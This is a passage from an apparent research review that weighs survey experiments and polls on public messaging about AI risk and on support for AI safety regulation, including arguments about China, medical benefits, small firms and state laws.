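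Even a large experiment estimates only an average effect, so a message that persuades 10% of people and puts off another 10% will appear to have none.

### The distraction hypothesis

Critics of extinction warnings often say that these warnings distract from harms AI already causes. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued this in *Scientific American* in 2023, and a *Nature* editorial that year made a similar case. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, an online panel of volunteers. Study 1 (February) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

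One group in each study read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They later realised that this wording mixed up several judgements. In Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential-risk group differed from the control group.

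| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
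| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was small. The rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale is about 6% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3% of the range and was no longer significant after adjustment.

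The p-values need adjusting for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they recorded them before collecting the data. If all 69 were false and each had a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, we would expect three or four to pass. The rise in the perceived likelihood of immediate harms in Study 2 has a p-value of 0.03 before adjustment, so it is only weak evidence of a real effect.

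One result does support the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but it is practically the same evidence as 0.049. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, because more people answered the question and the difference was slightly positive. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 would be surprising. However, the studies also differed in other ways, since half the people in Study 2 were British and each participant rated one statement per type of risk instead of all of them.

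Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that messages about AI's existential risks distract people from its immediate harms, which seems right for individual opinion. In Study 3, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely.

However, rating scales make distraction hard to detect, because a person can raise one rating without lowering another. A legislature with time for only one AI bill this year has to prioritise. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk would be a stricter test for distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

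For politics as a whole, the evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms comes from trends. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds it largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms did not fall as talk of extinction spread, and in some cases it grew. That counts against the idea that one concern simply replaces the other, but there was no control group, so attention to immediate harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

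Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, whether they supported AI governance and policies. These outcomes matter most to anyone trying to pass a law, but the article's main text gives no results for them. The reported results show that a few headlines can change a belief about what AI might do, but not whether they also increase support for safety standards.

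### Experiments that asked about regulation

A survey experiment in *Science Communication* (2025) asked about regulation. In May 2024, 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, 829 read a similar article on its benefits, and a control group of 1,330 read only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education, so the warnings were mostly about everyday life.

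On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points but had no significant effect on views of regulation.

So an article can make people much more pessimistic about AI while hardly changing how much regulation they want. Many people may already have thought regulation important, leaving little room for support to rise. Others may have become more worried about AI but no more confident that the government could help. The result for the benefits article is encouraging for supporters of regulation, because people who grew more hopeful about AI apparently still wanted it regulated.

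The article about risks also lowered people's faith in science's ability to solve problems by 0.22 points, which a campaigner might not want. It made people agree more strongly that scientists should understand the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it.

All of this experiment's comparisons with the control group are flawed, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article but had no equivalent way to remove hasty people from the control group. Random assignment makes groups alike only if researchers keep everyone or remove the same kinds of people from each group. If hasty people care less about regulation, removing them from the article groups would make both articles seem to raise support more than they did. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable, because the same rule applied to both.

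Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment run for a master's dissertation at Oxford. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and stressed efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. All three raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

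Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles weren't statistically significant. An automatically generated summary under the post still states that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 11 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question, so it had little chance of ranking the articles.

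The frightening article had a larger effect on other outcomes. After reading it, 9% of people rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group. It also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

Johanna suggests that the hopeful article worked partly because people found it credible and came away thinking that regulation would be effective. This is plausible, and it fits Engagious' finding that conservatives preferred specific policies to "more regulation". But nobody randomly assigned people to find an article credible, and someone who already favours a regulator may well find an article that supports one credible. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

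### A politician's statement on jobs

The largest experiment on AI and policy preferences was about AI's effect on jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. About 3,300 of them read no statement. The others read a three-paragraph statement on automation and AI by an invented politician. The optimistic politician promised new jobs and support for innovation, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined both positions. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

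In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows the change from those figures in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI shifts preferences but reduces mobilisation, which is too broad because only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. The pessimistic statement, a warning about jobs, most resembles a campaign for regulation. It made more people want action but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign.

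About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed it on Change.org. The researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the mobilisation effects in the table are based on what people said they would do.

The balanced statement gives some evidence of what happens when people hear both sides. It raised demand for intervention by 4 points. If the two sides had carried equal weight, the increase should have been about 2 points, halfway between the effects of the other statements. Warnings may count for more than promises, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Hearing one politician concede both points is also quite different from hearing two opponents attack each other.

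The statements mostly moved people who had started with a different view. The pessimistic and balanced statements increased worry about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic about AI and work. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among the pessimists. This fits Chong and Druckman's account, because when someone already gives a consideration a lot of weight, a statement has less room to increase it.

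All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for a group of policies that included stronger regulation of AI and the break-up of large technology companies, though the evidence for this is borderline. The optimistic politician's argument is unlikely to have persuaded people to support tighter rules, so the increase probably came from reading anything about AI, which got people thinking about it. Comparing a message with no message therefore mixes the effect of the argument with the effect of raising the subject. Giving the control group a neutral article about AI would separate the two.

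### Whether changed minds lead to signatures

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a campaign that changes people's opinions can assume they will also sign a petition. They had 14,779 British adults talk to an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform or animal welfare. The control group talked to an AI about something neutral. Only people who went to a separate website and entered their name and email address counted as having signed.

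The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. How much a conversation changed opinions was only weakly related to how much it increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

Those correlations are weak evidence on their own. With 15 data points, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce an estimate near zero, and random error in each effect lowers the estimate further. A comparison of two kinds of instruction is more convincing. Models told to rely on information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given other instructions. The effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second study,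 information had one of the largest effects on opinion and the smallest effect on signing.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Since most people already favour AI regulation, this suggests that a campaign seeking signatures might do better by making signing easy and immediate than by arguing the case again. One of the more effective strategies was having people plan when and how they would act, known as implementation intentions.

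None of the petitions in these experiments was reported to be about AI regulation, and participants were paid to have the conversation. Campaigners have to persuade people to listen for seven minutes unpaid, and the researchers think this may be the main obstacle.

### How long effects last

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their respondents. They found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any specific policy. They suggest that a short statement mostly brings a subject to mind for a while, whereas new information can have a longer effect. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also gave people other things to think about in the meantime.

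The follow-up was too small to show that the effect had vanished. With about 750 people in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about seven points or more, and the pessimistic statement's original effect was 6.7 points. If half of that effect had remained, the follow-up would probably not have detected it.

Conversations have had more lasting effects in some experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing political issues with an AI model that argued for one side. A month later, conversations with GPT-4o retained between 36% and 42% of their immediate effect. The decline was steeper in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where the effect of a conversation with an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up. The effect of skilled human persuaders fell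 from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

A campaign can use these results to guess how much of a smaller effect might last. Suppose 40% of an effect remains after one month, and 40% of that remains after the next. The 6.7-point effect of the pessimistic statement would then be about 1 point after two months, and detecting it would take around 30,000 people per group. Very few experiments on AI messages could detect an effect that small.

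A campaign can compensate for fading effects by repeating its message or delivering it shortly before a decision. An effect that lasts a week may be enough for a legislative vote a few days away, but it would do little for an election in six months.

### Why before-and-after tests are weaker

Some researchers skip the control group and ask people what they think before and after they read or watch something. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, did this in 2023 with Americans and Dutch people, using articles and videos about existential risk. Asking twice is better than asking once, but the second answer can differ for reasons other than the message. People who see the same question again after reading a warning can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. They have also spent several minutes thinking about AI, which might have changed their answers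 whatever the article said.

The audience can also be unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used this design at a public event at Harvard University. Earlier surveys had used the same wording for one of its questions, on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, but in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Because groups can differ this much, a change among people who chose to attend an event about AI may be a poor guide to how others would react.

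A first measurement is very useful when there is a control group, because researchers can then compare changes instead of levels. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer reduces the standard error by almost 30%. In the example with 1,000 people per group, this would lower the smallest reliably detectable effect from 6.3 points to about 4.5.

Asking people how a text changed their own views is a weaker method than either design. Wilson gave 100 people one of four texts about catastrophic risks, then asked how it had affected them. Overall, 79% said they were more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. In the randomised experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the most effective statement increased demand for intervention by 6.7 points. The two studies used different texts and questions, but those differences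 are probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

One explanation is that people use a question about change to say what they think now. A text that changes nobody's mind could then appear to be persuasive. If 70% of readers already supported regulation, and 60% of those supporters answered "more supportive" because it was the most favourable option, the survey would record that 42% of readers became more supportive. People are also poor at remembering what they used to think, and may assume that an article they find persuasive must have changed their mind.

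Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so the pilot could in principle compare them with each other. But only 25 people read each text, 20 from Prolific and five who were his friends or family. The 52% who became moderately or much more concerned after reading the analogy about superintelligence were 13 people. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average for both concern and support for regulation, but the differences between the four texts weren't significant.

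Wilson takes an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that reading the texts had a moderate impact on concern. But that statistic, Cohen's f, measures how much the four texts' effects on concern differed from one another. It would be zero if all four had raised concern equally, so it can't show how much any of them changed readers' concern.

### How a message can rank last and still change beliefs

Existential risk was the least compelling of six themes in the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Yet headlines about existential risk changed beliefs in two of Hoes and Gilardi's studies, and all three articles about catastrophe in Johanna's experiment raised support for a regulator. These results are compatible because people can prefer one message but be persuaded more by another.

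In a hypothetical example, most people pick a message about jobs as compelling because 75% of them already worry about losing work to AI. After reading it, 77% worry. A message about losing control of AI comes last because only 30% believe that could happen, but after reading it, 38% do. The less popular message therefore has four times the effect, 8 percentage points compared with 2. This could happen because a popular message may only repeat what people already think, while an unfamiliar one has more people left to persuade.

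These experiments don't show that extinction is the better theme. Hoes and Gilardi reported effects on beliefs about AI, and someone can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without supporting any particular law. Battiston and colleagues found that a warning about jobs raised demand for intervention, but that intervention might be a tax on robots rather than safety regulation. The experiments also differed in country, text length and control group, so their effect sizes can't be compared.

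To compare the messages directly, researchers would show each of the 18 messages from the MaxDiff test to a separate random group and ask everyone the same question about a specific safety standard. With a control group and 1,600 people in each group, the experiment would require about 30,000 people. It would reliably detect which messages raised support by five points or more, but it would be too small to rank the effective ones.

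## How the case for standards fares against the opposing case

Most of the experiments so far gave people only one side of the argument. Once legislators propose a bill, voters also hear from its opponents, who usually argue that binding standards would let China take the lead, delay medical and economic gains, burden small firms or add to a tangle of conflicting state laws.

### Falling behind China

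Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen making the first argument: "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". People who care about safety can make this argument too. If the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting military advantage, rules that bind only American companies could let a government that ignores them gain that advantage. The dangerous systems would still exist, and Americans would have less say in how they were tested.

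Many Americans accept part of the opposing case, that US leadership in AI is important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated its importance at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND calls this "a resounding yes" to the idea that the United States must win, which overstates the result, since a 6 is barely above the midpoint. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which used a verbal scale, reports that 43% called US leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll thought it important to stay ahead of China.

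None of these questions required people to give anything up. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should come before innovation. Since 81 and 69 add up to 150, at least half of the respondents must have held both views. These views are compatible, because a person can think one goal is important and another more important. But the question compared safety with innovation, so the 81% doesn't show how people would choose between safety and beating China.

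Poll ratings suggest that the public puts human control of AI ahead of competition with China. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reports. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar ranking in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens.

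### When people have to choose

Other pollsters did make people choose. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. TIME published a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute. The conservative America's New Majority Project asked people about limits on AI after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The table also includes the Napolitan News Service question about which kind of regulation is riskier.

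| Poll | The more cautious answer | The rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Careful development, to manage risks: about 80% | Rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use the US lead to stop any country from building powerful AI: 50% | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% |
| America's New Majority Project | Limits on AI development: 50% | Development as quickly as possible: 33% |
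| Napolitan News Service | Light regulation is the bigger risk: 43% | Strict rules that might let China lead are the bigger risk: 33% |

Caution wins each time, but its lead ranges from 10 to 60 points. Hardly anyone objects to being careful, so the Fox wording makes caution an easy choice. The Napolitan wording presents strict rules as dangerous in themselves, which is closer to what an opponent would say in a campaign.

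The polling firm Change Research asked voters about almost exactly the trade-off that opponents describe. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters polled in April preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead to China. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. A survey by the same firm in March 2025 found majorities both for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead. Swartz gives no percentages, so the April majority could be 51% or 75%, a difference that would matter a lot to a legislator in a close race.

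Some people may also doubt that they have to choose between regulation and a lead over China. In a January survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2025), voters considered two ways to keep that lead. Export controls and security requirements were preferred by 45%, subsidies and less regulation by 25%, and 30% weren't sure. Republicans split similarly, 45% to 27%. Deregulation was therefore the less popular option even in a question that assumed a race with China. However, the first option was about restricting China, so choosing it doesn't amount to supporting tests of American models.

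### Who responds to the China argument

America's New Majority Project, which opposes limits on AI development, came closest to measuring how the China argument affects support for limits. It asked people whether they favored limits or rapid development, before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for rapid development rose from 19% to 33%.

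That is a large change, but there was no control group, and respondents were not given a counterargument. The project's summary also omits the date, the sample size and the exact wording. A randomised experiment might well find a smaller effect. But half the respondents still wanted limits, even though the sponsor had every reason to make its case as strong as possible.

Before hearing the argument, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats favoured limits. They differed more over whether the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater risk than rapid development at home. Among Republicans, 47% thought so, compared with 37% of Democrats and 23% of Generation Z.

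Pew Research Center found similar differences in how many people called US leadership extremely or very important.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 34% | 29% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Men | 50% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 25% |

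Graduates also cared more about leadership than other people did, and RAND found more concern for it among people familiar with AI. Members of Congress are more likely than the average voter to be older male graduates who follow technology, which may partly explain why the argument does better in Washington.

Mentioning China may reverse the age pattern on regulation. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, older voters were much more likely than young voters to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But when Fox News asked in December 2025 about careful development versus staying ahead of countries like China, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose careful development. The polls were five months apart and the age groups were small, but the reversal fits Pew's result. A campaigner who tests a message on older voters without mentioning China may overestimate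 how firm their support is.

Another problem is that the argument usually warns about losing the lead, which assumes that listeners think America has one. Pew found that only 12% of Americans considered the United States more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was ahead and a third weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is already winning might find the race more urgent or think it is too late to bother.

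### An early experiment on the arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe described a randomised experiment on the race in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). They told all participants that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short news articles:

- The first called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a National Security Council official.
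- The second warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then considered two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

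The articles did little to change these views, except for the one that quoted Musk, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That doesn't necessarily mean that 27 in every 100 people changed their minds. If none of the articles had any effect, and the six comparisons (three articles by two policies) were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. It is also odd that the same warning had no clear effect when the article quoted Hawking instead.

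The first article is more relevant to safety standards because it argued for racing. It had no clear effect, but the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore shows that an official's call to win the race added little, but it doesn't show what would happen if people hadn't heard of the race. Participants also judged military spending, not rules on testing. An experiment on safety standards with a control group that reads nothing about China would be much more useful, but no one seems to have published one.

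### How the race argument gained influence in Washington

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021, a commission created by Congress and led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for far more military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that when the commission closed that October, its leaders founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private body with the same goals.

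Under President Biden, fear of China mainly led to restrictions on China, such as the 2022 limits on exports of advanced chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for tighter controls and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.

Opponents of regulation used the same fear of losing to China to argue against it. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website which warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said this showed that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws said that year that the country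 would lose the race without it. Congress did not enact the moratorium.

Abiri, a law professor, argues that deregulating to win the race makes sense only if a lead would last, regulation slows companies down a lot, and racing without safeguards makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

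A defender of the race could use the same figures to argue that with so small a gap, even a short delay matters. The two sides disagree about whether being ahead for a few months brings a lasting advantage. If it does, a small lead is worth protecting, but otherwise it isn't worth giving up safety for. Neither polls nor the size of the gap can settle this.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on what a standard requires. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a rule adds three months of testing before each release. If developers keep working on the next model during testing, every release comes three months later, so the lead falls to three months and stays there. A rule that stopped work during testing would add another delay with every model. Abiri goes further and claims that regulation often speeds up innovation, but much of the research on this is about environmental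 rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

Other critics say the race story is wrong about China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that China's leaders treat AI as a tool for economic, political and social goals. The country's main AI plan is about spreading applications through industry and doesn't mention superintelligence. AI Now adds that China regulates its own technology companies on competition and data. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, so it isn't a neutral observer. China's priorities could change quickly if its leaders came to think superintelligence was close.

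### Lost medical and economic gains

If AI could help scientists find a cancer drug a year sooner, a rule that delayed AI by a year would lead to deaths. Those deaths would be as real as deaths caused by an unsafe system, but campaigns couldn't feature the patients' families because no one could identify who had died from the delay. Slower growth would also leave less money for hospitals and pensions.

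Few people choose faster AI development over safety rules when pollsters present the two as a trade-off. In a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of people, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The project is concerned with competition against China, so it is unlikely to have worded the question to favour regulation. But the drawback in its question, as in Quinnipiac's similar one, is slower AI development, which many people don't mind.

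Many polls also ask people to weigh safety against innovation, which matters less to the public than economic growth. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, while most said this of growing the economy, according to the Los Angeles Times. Republicans cared more about growth than Democrats did. Opponents of a bill would be wiser to talk about wages than about innovation.

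Some evidence suggests that people don't accept medical AI just because it performs better. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people how they would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Both AI and a human were chosen by 81%, while 14% wanted a human alone and 3% wanted AI alone. But people could choose both without giving up the AI's accuracy. The answers would bear more directly on safety standards if a human check had meant waiting another month for the result.

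The experiments that presented AI's promise found little or no effect on demand for regulation. But neither the article about AI's benefits in the *Science Communication* study nor the optimistic politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment claimed that a particular safety rule would delay a particular benefit, as an opponent would. The techno-optimist script in Engagious' dial tests was too weak to test that claim.

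A better survey would randomly assign people to read that a testing requirement would delay a new treatment by one month, six months or two years. If support stayed at 80% whatever the delay, the medical argument would persuade few people. If it fell to 40% at six months, legislators would have to show that the required tests were quick.

### Burdens on small firms

A fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. A $500,000 audit takes 10% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $5 million, but only 0.0025% of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. Standards could therefore protect the largest AI companies from competition. That would be unwelcome to voters who support regulation because they distrust those companies. In September, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders.

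Supporters usually reply that a bill can exempt small developers. An exemption weakens the argument but doesn't fully answer it, because a start-up that builds on a large company's model could still lose access if the company decided that releasing the model had become too risky.

The California Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047 combined the argument that the bill would hurt start-ups with several others, so no one can tell how much of the opposition came from that concern. To find out, a pollster could describe the same bill to two random groups and tell only one about the cost to small firms. Telling a third group that small firms are exempt, which is the usual reply, would show whether that reply works.

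### Conflicting state laws

A developer can't easily sell one version of a model in California and another in Texas. If fifty states each set their own tests and reporting deadlines, a company would have to meet all of them, and the strictest large state might in practice make the rules for everyone. Transformer quotes the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, warning that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American innovation and help China surge ahead.

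Polls on who should regulate AI don't show a strong preference for either the federal government or the states. When Fox News asked voters in December to choose one overseer, 28% picked the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The federal government did better against the states in Fox's May poll, which let people assign responsibility to more than one overseer. In that poll, 54% said the industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the federal government should and 39% said state governments should.

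However, the May question doesn't show support for self-regulation, because "responsibility" is ambiguous. Some of the 54% may have wanted companies to write their own rules, while others may have wanted to hold companies to account when something goes wrong.

These polls also didn't ask about preemption. Someone who prefers that Congress regulate AI might still want her state to act while Congress does nothing, and participants in Engagious' dial tests supported such a policy. Demand Progress did ask Democrats about preemption, but its question mentioned Trump, which makes the answers hard to interpret.

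The complaint about conflicting state laws is more an argument for one federal standard than an argument against standards. A legislator could fully accept it and still vote for mandatory national testing. It counts against regulation only if the federal measure blocks state laws without replacing them. Pollsters studying preemption should therefore ask separately about a federal law that replaces state standards with equally strict ones and a law that only removes them.

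### How much support the objections take away

The China argument has the largest measured effect, a 16-point fall in support for limits, but that figure is uncertain because there was no control group. Older people and Republicans are probably the most open to it, judging by how important they consider American leadership. The best figure for the argument about AI's benefits is the 2.6-point fall in demand for political intervention after the optimistic politician's statement about jobs. The polls on small firms and conflicting state laws can't be used to estimate either argument's effect.

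An adequate experiment would first give everyone the same case for one specific standard, such as testing before release. One group would read nothing else, four would each read one objection, and four would each read an objection and then a reply. With 1,600 people in each of the nine groups (14,400 in total), the experiment could reliably detect an objection that lowered support for the standard by five points.

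## Who makes the argument, and the pull of party

In a real campaign, voters also know who is making each argument. The same call for outside testing of AI may persuade different people when it comes from a president, a computer scientist, a pastor or the head of an AI company.

### Credible sources and party cues

Source credibility is how far listeners think a speaker knows the subject and tells the truth about it. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but varied the supposed author. For example, they attributed an article on nuclear-powered submarines to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students more often moved towards the article's view when they trusted its supposed author. Four weeks later that difference had gone, perhaps because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with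 its author.

A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand that people use to form their own position. In experiments Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy almost entirely by which party they thought supported it, and denied that this had influenced them. But the political scientist John Bullock found in 2011 that when people read a detailed description of a policy, its content affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did.

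The two mechanisms should affect opinion on AI differently. If people in both parties trust a scientist, her support for mandatory testing should move opinion in both parties in the same direction. An endorsement from President Trump should move the parties apart, so researchers need to report its effect separately for each party.

Zaller argues that opinion on a new issue can change quickly once party leaders take sides, because most people have few other considerations to weigh against their party's position. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the 2024 Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally well. By 2026, Republicans' views had become more positive and Democrats' much more negative. An administration that favoured rapid AI development took office between the two polls, which fits Zaller's theory. However, Democrats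 also had other reasons to think less of these companies.

### A scientist or a journalist

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 American participants from Prolific. It randomised both the message about AI and the source cited for it. One text said that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and another said that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries. Each text had two nearly identical versions, one citing a scientific source and the other a news article. A control group read nothing.

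The texts had large effects on beliefs about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's expectations by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered them by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points, from 41.7 in the control group. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.069), although the paper's abstract lists it among the findings.

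Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the source had minimal impact. It significantly affected only one of more than a dozen outcomes, people's preference for a fridge with AI, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

The evidence is less clear for regulation. The negative text raised support by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and by about 3.3 points when it cited the news, with the second figure inferred from the combined result. Based on the p-values, the difference between those effects has a margin of error of roughly ±6 points, so the true difference could be zero or larger than the negative text's average effect.

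The experiment also compared two fairly similar sources. Neither the scientist nor the news outlet was named or linked to a party, and the news article was itself about research. The questionnaire didn't ask which party people supported, so the experiment can't show whether Republicans and Democrats reacted differently.

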